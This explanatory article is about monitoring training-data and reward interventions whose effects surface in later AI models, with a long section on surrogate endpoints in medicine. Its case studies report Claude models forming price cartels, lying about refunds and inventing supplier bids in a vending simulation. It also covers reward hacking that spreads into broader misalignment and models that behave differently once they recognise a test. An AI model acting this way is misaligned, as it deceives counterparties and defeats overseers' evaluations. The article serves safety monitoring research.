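# Monitoring interventions whose effects appear only in future AI model generations

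## How a change in data or rules reaches a later model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, called the corpus, which shapes what the model knows and how it behaves. Some people therefore try to change a model by changing the corpus, or by changing the rules for which writing it includes and which behaviour training rewards. An intervention is a deliberate change of this kind, made before developers train the model it is meant to affect.

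A filter chosen this spring may change the behaviour of a model that nobody will use until next year, after the money for training it has been spent. Monitoring such an intervention means estimating its effect on the future model (the target model) before that model exists, then checking the estimate once it does. Both depend on knowing how text on a web page comes to affect a model's behaviour, and at which steps it can be lost.

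### Tokens, loss and compute

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they start out random. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more likely.

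The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss, as *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, that token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The loss is the average surprisal over all the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. Developers also quote perplexity, which gives the same information on a different scale. Losses are only comparable when measured on the same text, so *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI data from 13 models tested on one fixed dataset held out of training.

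A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a scoring rule. Loss and benchmark scores usually improve together, but not always. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, including mistakes, tried giving a mostly trained model extra text from "high quality" sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia. Loss on similar text fell, so the change would have looked successful to anyone watching only the loss. But task scores did not improve until the team also mixed in FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. The team guessed that scholarly text contains too few things like multiple-choice questions.

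Training compute is the amount of arithmetic a training run takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The usual estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this formula to a range of open models and gives 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

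### The training stages

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example of how a model is trained because the institute released the data and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) estimate that the whole training process for the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

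Pretraining comes first and takes most of that time. The model learns to predict general text, in this case 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% are from web pages, 14% are from academic PDFs, and the rest are mostly code and mathematics. A data recipe is the choice of sources, filters, deduplication and proportions that produces such a mix. Pretraining used to account for 90–99% of all training compute, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, but later stages can now use a good deal too.

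Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected or synthetic material. *OctoThinker*, a study of the stage, traces the name to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining figure, and more than half of them came from sources labelled synthetic. Another open model, SmolLM3, used 3.2 trillion tokens in its middle stages after 8 trillion in pretraining, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

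Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, commonly in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In preference optimisation, it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this last step as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Pretraining loss does not depend on this step, so a pretraining loss curve cannot show whether something the model picked up in pretraining is still there after post-training.

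Real training runs can be less orderly than this. Marin began training its 8-billion-parameter model without a settled recipe, ran low on its main web dataset after about 3.7 trillion tokens, and later switched to a different one. An intervention on the first dataset would have affected only part of that model's training.

### Kinds of intervention

Several interventions rely on synthetic documents, which are texts a language model writes for another model to train on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a model generates documents that reinforce some proposition and the developer trains on them as though they were extra pretraining data. A typical batch in that study was 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

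The main kinds of intervention are these:

- Filtering text out. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a blocklist over a pretraining corpus to remove discussion of AI. It flagged 9.3% of the data, and they filled the gap by resampling the rest.
- Adding synthetic documents. Anthropic trained Claude models on generated texts about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories of AIs behaving admirably.
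- Publishing text in the hope that models will learn from it. A writer who worries that science fiction teaches models to act like villains can post stories about decent machines on the open web.
- Blocking crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. A site owner lists unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt. The crawler that gathered academic PDFs for Olmo 3 obeyed such files, though others need not.
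- Changing a company's rule on user chats. A chatbot provider that has kept conversations out of training might start to include them unless a user objects. Chats can also act indirectly: Ettinger and colleagues used WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, among the model examples of good text for the classifier that graded their web pages.
- Changing a reward. In the setup of *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a judge model checks each answer against a written constitution, and its verdict sets the reward. Edit the constitution or the judge's instructions, and the same training run pushes towards different behaviour.

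### From a web page to a behaviour

Text can change a later model only if four things happen: the text exists, a developer collects and keeps it, the model learns from it, and the effect survives later training and shows in the model's behaviour. Each step can fail and can be measured separately.

In an invented example, a charity publishes 10,000 short stories in which an AI system admits its mistakes. Each story is 840 tokens long, about the average for a web page in the Olmo 3 data pool, so the set totals 8.4 million tokens. The stories' existence is easy to verify by counting the pages and checking that they load.

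Most text disappears during collection. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. One of its snapshots holds about 3 billion pages, 2 billion of them already in earlier snapshots, according to *Krutrim LLM* (2024). Suppose 6,000 of the charity's stories get into the archive. The Olmo 3 team used 104 snapshots, ending on 31 December 2024, so a story posted on 1 January 2025 would not be in any of them. Rules on length, spam, symbols, repetition and language then cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Of these, 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix.

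Applying those average rates to the charity's stories would underestimate how many survive, because filtering and deduplication mainly remove spam, foreign-language pages and copies, while the stories are original and in English. The table shows both the average rates and a more generous guess, in which 80% of the stories pass the filters and 75% of those survive deduplication.

| Step | Stories left at Olmo 3's average rates | Stories left on the gentler guess |
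|---|---|---|
| Published | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Collected (60% assumed) | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Past the filters | 922 | 4,800 |
| After deduplication | 230 | 3,600 |
| In the final mix | 75 | 1,173 |
| Tokens, at 840 per story | 63,000 | 985,000 |
| Share of 5.93 trillion tokens | 1 in 94 million | 1 in 6 million |

The charity's stories could make up a larger share of the training data if they were rated highly, because the Olmo 3 recipe repeats the best-rated web pages up to seven times. If all 10,000 stories got through filtering and appeared seven times, they would make up 58.8 million tokens, or one token in 100,000. The share could also be smaller, because stories written from a single template might count as near-copies of one another, and deduplication would then keep only one from each cluster.

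These rates describe particular data recipes rather than the web as a whole. Deduplication removed only 11.6% of tokens in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which started largely from datasets that others had already cleaned. Text that a developer keeps may still not be used in training. The training run in *Closing the Loop* (2026) used 210 billion tokens from a corpus of 2.28 trillion, about 9%. Researchers can search the corpus for the stories if they have access to it, but otherwise they have to rely on indirect tests.

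The dose, meaning the amount of altered material a model trains on, depends heavily on the training stage at which the text is added. If all 10,000 stories appear once in a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, they make up one token in 12,000, about 60 times the share they would have from a single pass in pretraining. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the same number of synthetic documents per fact, but in a fine-tuning run devoted to that one fact. A result from that kind of experiment is weak evidence of what 10,000 pages scattered through a web corpus would do.

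Whether the model learns from the text depends on how the text is written as well as how much of it there is. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested ways of implanting false facts in models and found that the documents most needed to be consistent with one another and to state the fact directly. Realism mattered much less, and replacing invented institutions with well-known ones made little difference. The charity would do better to make its stories agree with each other than to attribute them to famous authors. Developers can test for learning by measuring the model's loss on unseen stories of the same kind, or by asking it questions that the stories would help it answer.

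Post-training comes next, and it can shrink or even reverse an effect. Tice and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for another. (Making up 1% of Olmo 3's mix would take some 70 million of the charity's stories.) On two-choice questions about what an AI would do, the untouched model picked the bad option 45% of the time before post-training, and the model with good examples 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the figures were 34% and 9%, so the gap narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. The model with bad examples started out worse than the untouched model, at 51%, but ended up better, so a forecast from the pretrained model alone would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

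Training on a large amount of data does not guarantee the intended effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 56,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents presented reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) as compatible with good behaviour. They were meant to prevent a model that later learned to reward-hack from misbehaving more widely, but they failed to do so.

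So if the charity tests a new model and finds no change, it cannot tell from that result alone whether the crawler missed the stories, a filter dropped them, there were too few to have an effect, or post-training undid the effect. To find out, it would need to measure at each step, and the early measurements are the cheapest.

A changed reward reaches a model more directly than changed web text does, because the model writes the text itself during training and no crawler is involved. But a habit that the reward instills can enter another developer's training data through text the model writes. Olmo 3's midtraining mix, for example, includes quiz questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit threads, mathematics that Qwen3 rewrote, and reasoning traces from Gemini.

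## Why effects appear late and are hard to reverse

A habit that one model learns can also pass to the same company's later models. OpenAI reported that this happened over several releases of the models behind ChatGPT and traced the habit to one reward. Anthropic reported that part of a model's training made it less honest, and left that part out of the next version. Both companies saw the effect only in a finished model and had to work backwards to find the cause.

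### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, where a single use could seem charming. Most training faults lower a test score or cause a jump in some training metric, but this one did neither, and the increases did not look alarming at the time.

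A few months later GPT-5.4 used the words still more, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which was set through a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). The "Nerdy" prompt instructed the model to be a playful, wise mentor with a passion for science. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest. If the model had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

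OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them, which nobody had intended.

A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses with it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to the unprompted responses. This evidence is indirect, because some other cause could have increased mentions in both. Training a copy of the model without that reward would be a better test, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

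Reusing the model's answers made the habit harder to get rid of. Developers may take some of the answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes the loop that follows. A reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model comes to mention goblins more often. Its answers then go into the fine-tuning data, and training on them strengthens the habit again. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and a whole family of other tics: raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

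A loop like this can make a small quirk common within a few releases. A rise of 175% multiplies a rate by 2.75, and three such rises would multiply it by about 21. OpenAI gives a figure only for the first rise, so the actual growth may have been slower or faster.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it launched without the Nerdy personality.

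Filtering out words that mention a trait may not stop later models from learning it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) discusses subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through text that never mentions it. For example, a model could in principle learn to bring up goblins from a set of answers with every mention of goblins deleted.

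### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

Unlike the harmless goblins, Anthropic's case involved lying. Some of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It emails suppliers, haggles, sets prices and restocks, and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The simulation encourages such conduct because its instructions threaten to shut down agents that do not maximise their profits.

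Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against AI agents that try to cheat it had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs, an outside tester, then found no deception in the new model, though it still fixed prices, less often than before.

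A reviewer might well have approved the training data on bargaining and spotting fraud, because it does not appear to teach lying. In tests by Ye and colleagues, machine-learning researchers who tried to predict such side effects from the data did only a little better than chance.

Anthropic says the business training contributed to the dishonesty but does not say how much, and it reports no comparison between two models that differed only in that training. The behaviour also predates Opus 4.7. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a blog summary from early February, lists price collusion, deception and false claims among that model's faults. It is not publicly known whether Opus 4.6 received the same business training, so the problem may have had more than one source.

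Removing the training weakened other abilities. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 fell for scammers more easily than Opus 4.7 and negotiated worse deals. At maximum reasoning effort, its final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At "High", the next setting tested, the balances were $5,787 and $7,971. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also found that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

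The 73% drop at maximum effort probably overstates the effect. At that setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory sooner and compressed its notes more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it lose information. The 27% drop at High effort is a better estimate, though it also reflects every other difference between the two models.

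Other changes between the versions may or may not have the same cause. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. According to Anthropic, it was also about a quarter as likely to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. The company does not attribute either change to the missing business training.

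### When the next model inherits an effect

A simple condition covers both cases. Start the clock when an effect first shows in a model that people can test. Let *n* be the time until someone notices it, *d* the further time until someone finds the cause, and *T* the time from the start of the clock until the developer settles the data and rewards for the next model. The next model inherits the effect if

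*n* + *d* > *T*

In the goblin case, *n* was short, since OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and counted the words the same month, though the habit may have begun somewhat earlier. Finding the cause took much longer. OpenAI connected the habit with the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4 appeared, and retired the personality in mid-March, about four months after the first count. It has not published the dates when it identified the reward or began training GPT-5.5, but it says the training began first, so *n* + *d* was greater than *T*.

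Most of the delay came between the first count and the second investigation, when the habit seemed too trivial to pursue. Faster detection would have helped little in this case, because OpenAI had the November figures within weeks. If someone had run a simple count of goblin mentions by personality in November, they might have found the pattern before GPT-5.5's data was final.

Anthropic's case fits the condition less well. Deceptive business conduct was on record for Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. The behaviour appeared again despite ten weeks of warning. But if Opus 4.6's conduct had some other cause, Opus 4.7 acquired the effect afresh rather than inheriting it.

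*T* also differs between training stages. Developers must settle the pretraining text early but can still change rewards and fine-tuning examples months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, and the model came out on 24 July. Web pages from June would have been too late to add to its knowledge, even if Anthropic was still adjusting its post-training then. The goblins entered through post-training, and OpenAI missed even that later deadline. Developers have less time to act on an effect that comes from the web corpus.

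Sometimes nobody finds the cause. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on a tendency it calls biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on with a task. The company searched its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause. The tendency did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. Adding more training environments aimed at good conduct reduced it, so the company could partly correct the problem without knowing its cause. One of the incidents that prompted the search took place in January, but Anthropic did not identify it until August, which makes *n* about seven months.

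Developers can find problems earlier by testing a model during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live assessment during training, and that the assessment found several problems. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used automated tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from across training. Developers can also consider problems found at this stage when deciding whether to continue the run.

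### Degrees of lock-in

An effect is locked in when it is in a model's trained weights. Only further training or a new training run could then remove it, and even those might not work. How much lock-in matters depends on which remedy would work and who can apply it.

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to avoid the behavior, which hides the effect without removing it. OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added a line to Codex's standing instructions to suppress the habit. Such a line works immediately but doesn't change the weights, so the habit can return wherever the instruction is missing. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for users who want the goblins back.

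A more thorough fix is to return to the pretrained model, change the reward or examples that caused the problem, and repeat post-training. This should remove an effect that post-training caused, unless the new examples reintroduce it. Training the faulty model further is easier but less reliable. The Decoder describes an Anthropic experiment on a model that had learned to reward-hack and had become misaligned more broadly. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned on programming tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

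An effect that comes from the pretraining corpus can partly survive post-training, as in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Removing it may then require a new pretraining run. Pretraining took up most of Olmo 3's $2.75 million training process, and the largest commercial models need far more computing power. A company will rarely pay for a new run to remove a verbal tic, and is more likely to correct the corpus for the next model and leave the current one as it is.

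A company that serves a model only from its own computers can replace it for everyone at once, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, though it cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one. People may also have built other models from the faulty weights or trained models on data generated with them, and those models can keep the effect after the original is no longer used.

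### What short release cycles change

Fast releases let a company quickly correct some effects in models it serves itself. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, 42 days after Opus 4.7, so users who switched immediately were affected by the older model's business training for only six weeks. Ye and colleagues write that the dishonesty was discovered after deployment. If so, Anthropic diagnosed the problem, retrained the model and tested it within those 42 days. But the system card does not date the discovery, and the work may have started earlier.

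Frequent releases also shorten *T*, because the developer settles the next model's data sooner. A company with several models in development can also correct one while another goes ahead unchanged. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 twelve days after Opus 4.8, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that Andon Labs found a partial regression. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. Both tactics resembled the conduct of Opus 4.7. In a separate set of simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counted price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the count is suggestive at best. Anthropic gives no cause for the regression. The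 two models were probably in training at the same time, and twelve days gave developers very little time to apply lessons from one to the other.

In May, Anthropic said it was working on training to restore business skill while keeping the model's conduct ethical. Claude Opus 5 followed in July and had the best results so far on the company's own broad audit of behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 in Andon Labs' vending simulation while making up bids from suppliers.

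## When an early measurement can stand in for a later outcome

Anthropic found several problems by testing Claude 4 during training. To judge an intervention before training begins, developers need a leading indicator, a quantity they can measure now and use to predict the effect on the target model. They might score a small model trained on the altered text, or count how many of the altered documents reach the corpus.

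A drug trial that counts deaths can take years, so medicine has long relied on measurements that change sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Doctors call these surrogate endpoints. The word surrogate is best kept for a leading indicator with evidence that effects on it predict effects on the outcome people care about. Many plausible indicators have turned out to lack that evidence, sometimes after doctors had already acted on them.

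### The CAST trial

Heart attack survivors who develop frequent early heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the early beats, so it was reasonable to hope that these drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes 2,309 patients with six or more early beats an hour, who first tried one or more of three drugs. A drug suppressed the early beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to receive either the drug or a placebo.

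Everyone in the main trial had therefore already done well on the surrogate. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped giving the two drugs.

In the final results, reported in *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators could not explain the difference. The randomised comparison revealed a danger that earlier company records of more than 3,000 patients on these drugs had not shown, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990).

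In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. CAST fits this description if suppressing early beats does some good by itself. But it may do none, if the early beats were only a sign of a damaged heart. The trial could not separate these two explanations, but a doctor who had watched only the heartbeats would have been misled either way. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists several other cases, including fluoride treatment for osteoporosis, which made bones denser while the number of fractures rose.

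### Prentice's criterion

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates, which requires that a treatment affect the surrogate if and only if it affects the true outcome. If a surrogate meets this test, a trial that measures it can replace a trial that measures the outcome, at least for deciding whether the treatment has any effect.

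Write W for the treatment (1 if a patient gets it, 0 if not), S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Prentice's criterion is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient had gives no further information about the outcome. Prentice stated this for death rates over time, using the surrogate's whole history up to each moment. He added that the surrogate must have some bearing on the outcome, since otherwise a treatment could change the surrogate by any amount without affecting the outcome.

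The average outcome in each group is then

E[Y | W] = Σ E[Y | S = s] × P(S = s | W), summed over all values s

W appears only in the last factor, so the treatment can change the average outcome only by changing how often each value of the surrogate occurs. CAST did not meet this criterion. If it had, and fewer early beats went with fewer deaths, patients on the drugs would have died less often than the others. They died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of early beats did not capture.

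The criterion is hard to meet even when the surrogate is close to the outcome. Prentice discusses using "advanced" breast cancer in place of deaths from breast cancer when comparing screening programmes. Screening may change how many women develop advanced cancer, but among women who have it, those who were screened and those who weren't must have the same risk of death. The same must hold among women who don't have it. The definition of "advanced" must therefore be broad enough to leave out only cancers that hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that the cancers it includes are equally dangerous in screened and unscreened women.

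A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, a test score that works for comparing sets of synthetic documents may not work for comparing rewards, because a reward can change behaviour through a different mechanism.

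Researchers who have data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome can check the criterion by predicting the outcome from the other two. If the treatment still improves the prediction when the surrogate is included, the surrogate does not capture the treatment's full effect on the outcome. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often a surrogate would meet the criterion. He cited a large trial in which the intervention lowered blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without producing the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

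### Why correlation is not enough

Even if models with higher scores on a safety test also behave better once people use them, an intervention that raises the score won't necessarily improve behaviour. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains why the same inference fails in cancer research. A surrogate can help a doctor predict which patients will do well without showing which treatments work.

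Their main example is breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery. In some patients, no tumour is left by the time of surgery, which doctors call a pathological complete response. At any given time afterwards, these patients' rate of relapse, death and similar events is 0.44 times that of other patients. But in 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, treatments that produced more complete responses were hardly any better at preventing those events. The treatments' effect on complete response accounted for 3% of the variation between trials in their effect on those events (R² = 0.03). By contrast, disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning, was a good surrogate for overall survival in one type of early breast cancer, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials.

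Such failures can happen when something else drives both measurements. A patient with a mild cancer is more likely both to have a complete response and to live long, whatever the treatment. Similarly, a company that takes more care over post-training its language models may get better test scores and better behaviour, so the two rise together across its releases. Adding documents that raise the score would not make the company more careful, so behaviour might not improve. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such a hidden common cause leads people to overestimate long-term effects.

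People also react to the surrogate. Doctors who find leftover tumour may prescribe stronger drugs after surgery, and if those drugs work, they can cancel out the advantage of the treatment that produced more complete responses. Similarly, if a developer gives extra safety training to its low-scoring models, the score might look useless for prediction because the developer acted on it.

### The surrogate index

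Economists who study schools or job training often have to wait decades to learn how a programme affected people's earnings. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict the final outcome by combining several early measurements. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who got the treatment and their early measurements, but not the final outcome. The second is older and records both the early measurements and the final outcome, but it need not record any treatment.

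From the older data, researchers estimate the surrogate index, which is the average final outcome for people with given early measurements S and given background characteristics X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's. If the relation is linear, this is the same as multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's coefficient in the older data, then adding up the results.

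The answer equals the true long-term effect under these assumptions:

- Nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the treatment and how they turn out. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The early measurements satisfy Prentice's criterion, given X.
- The relation between S and Y is the same in the experiment as in the older data. Athey and colleagues call this comparability. It also requires the older data to cover the values of S that occur in the experiment.

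With only these two datasets, nobody can test the assumptions. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on a case where they already knew the long-term effect. GAIN was a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, it raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set Riverside's nine-year results aside, built an index from 13,725 people in three other places, and tried to recover the 6.4-point effect from Riverside's early results. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will last.

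| Quarters of early data | Estimate if the effect so far lasts | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| True nine-year effect | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |

After a year and a half, the index was nearly right, while the simpler method gave an estimate almost twice the true effect because the programme's benefits faded. An effect measured before post-training can also fade, as the effect of Tice and colleagues' good examples did.

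But the accuracy depended on the assumptions. The six-quarter data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4 without Prentice's criterion, and from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4 without comparability. The second range was so wide partly because GAIN had a large effect on early employment. The more a treatment changes the surrogate, the more the estimate depends on how much the later outcome changes with each unit of the surrogate.

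Comparability is the assumption most likely to fail for language models. The other GAIN sites belonged to the same programme in the same state, whereas the next model may be larger than any past model, have different post-training, and be better at noticing when someone is testing it. An intervention might also raise a score above any past model's, and the index would then be an extrapolation. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with hidden common causes, but it does not solve the lack of data on models that do not exist yet.

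Surrogates have a good record at online platforms, which run thousands of short experiments a year and want to know how each change will affect users months later. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (*Evaluating for the Long Term*, 2026) collected the views of experts from 15 platforms, who mostly agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

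The exceptions tend to involve quality. For example, for a random group of users, Facebook weakened the parts of its ranking system that held back clickbait and similar material. After a month, those users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The platforms' record is less encouraging for language models than it looks, because their most reliable surrogate is usually a shorter measurement of the outcome itself, such as two weeks of activity in place of two months. For language models, the surrogate may be a small model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which differ in kind from the outcome, a large model's behavior in real use.

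### An invented data intervention

Suppose a developer is thinking of adding synthetic documents about AI safety to its midtraining mix. It trains two proxy models, which are small models used to estimate what the documents will do to the large one. On a multiple-choice safety test scored from 0 to 1, the model with the documents gets 0.85 and the model without them gets 0.55, a gain of 0.30. Among the developer's past models, each extra unit of score has gone with 0.5 units of good conduct, meaning the share of realistic tasks on which a model behaves well. Assume the target model's score would rise by the same 0.30. The surrogate index then predicts

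0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15

or 15 more tasks in every hundred on which the model behaves well.

But the documents also describe safety tests in detail. A model that learns from them gets better at recognising a test, and behaves worse when it sees no sign of one. This costs 0.10 in good conduct, and the real effect is

0.5 × 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.05

The test score correctly indicated that the documents would improve conduct, but it overstated the improvement by a factor of three. If the offsetting harm had been 0.20 instead, the documents would have reduced good conduct by 0.05 while raising the score just as much as before, which is the surrogate paradox. The break-even point is an offsetting harm of 0.15, and the developer cannot tell from the score whether the actual harm is above or below it. Researchers have seen real gains on multiple-choice tests fail to carry over to behaviour, so scores and conduct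 can diverge in practice.

The developer could detect the problem using Prentice's criterion if it had finished models to compare. Among models with the same score, those trained on the documents would behave well at a rate 0.10 lower than the others. Before those models exist, the developer can add a second indicator.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict sales well for informative adverts, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Measuring time spent on the seller's site as well as clicks reduces the error. Here, the developer could measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test. Suppose the documents raise that rate by 0.25, and among past models with equal scores, good conduct was 0.4 units lower for each unit increase in the rate. If the coefficient on the score stays at 0.5, the index becomes 0.5 × 0.30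 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is correct. This works only if someone thought to measure test recognition and past models differed enough in it to estimate the 0.4.

### Questions to ask of a leading indicator

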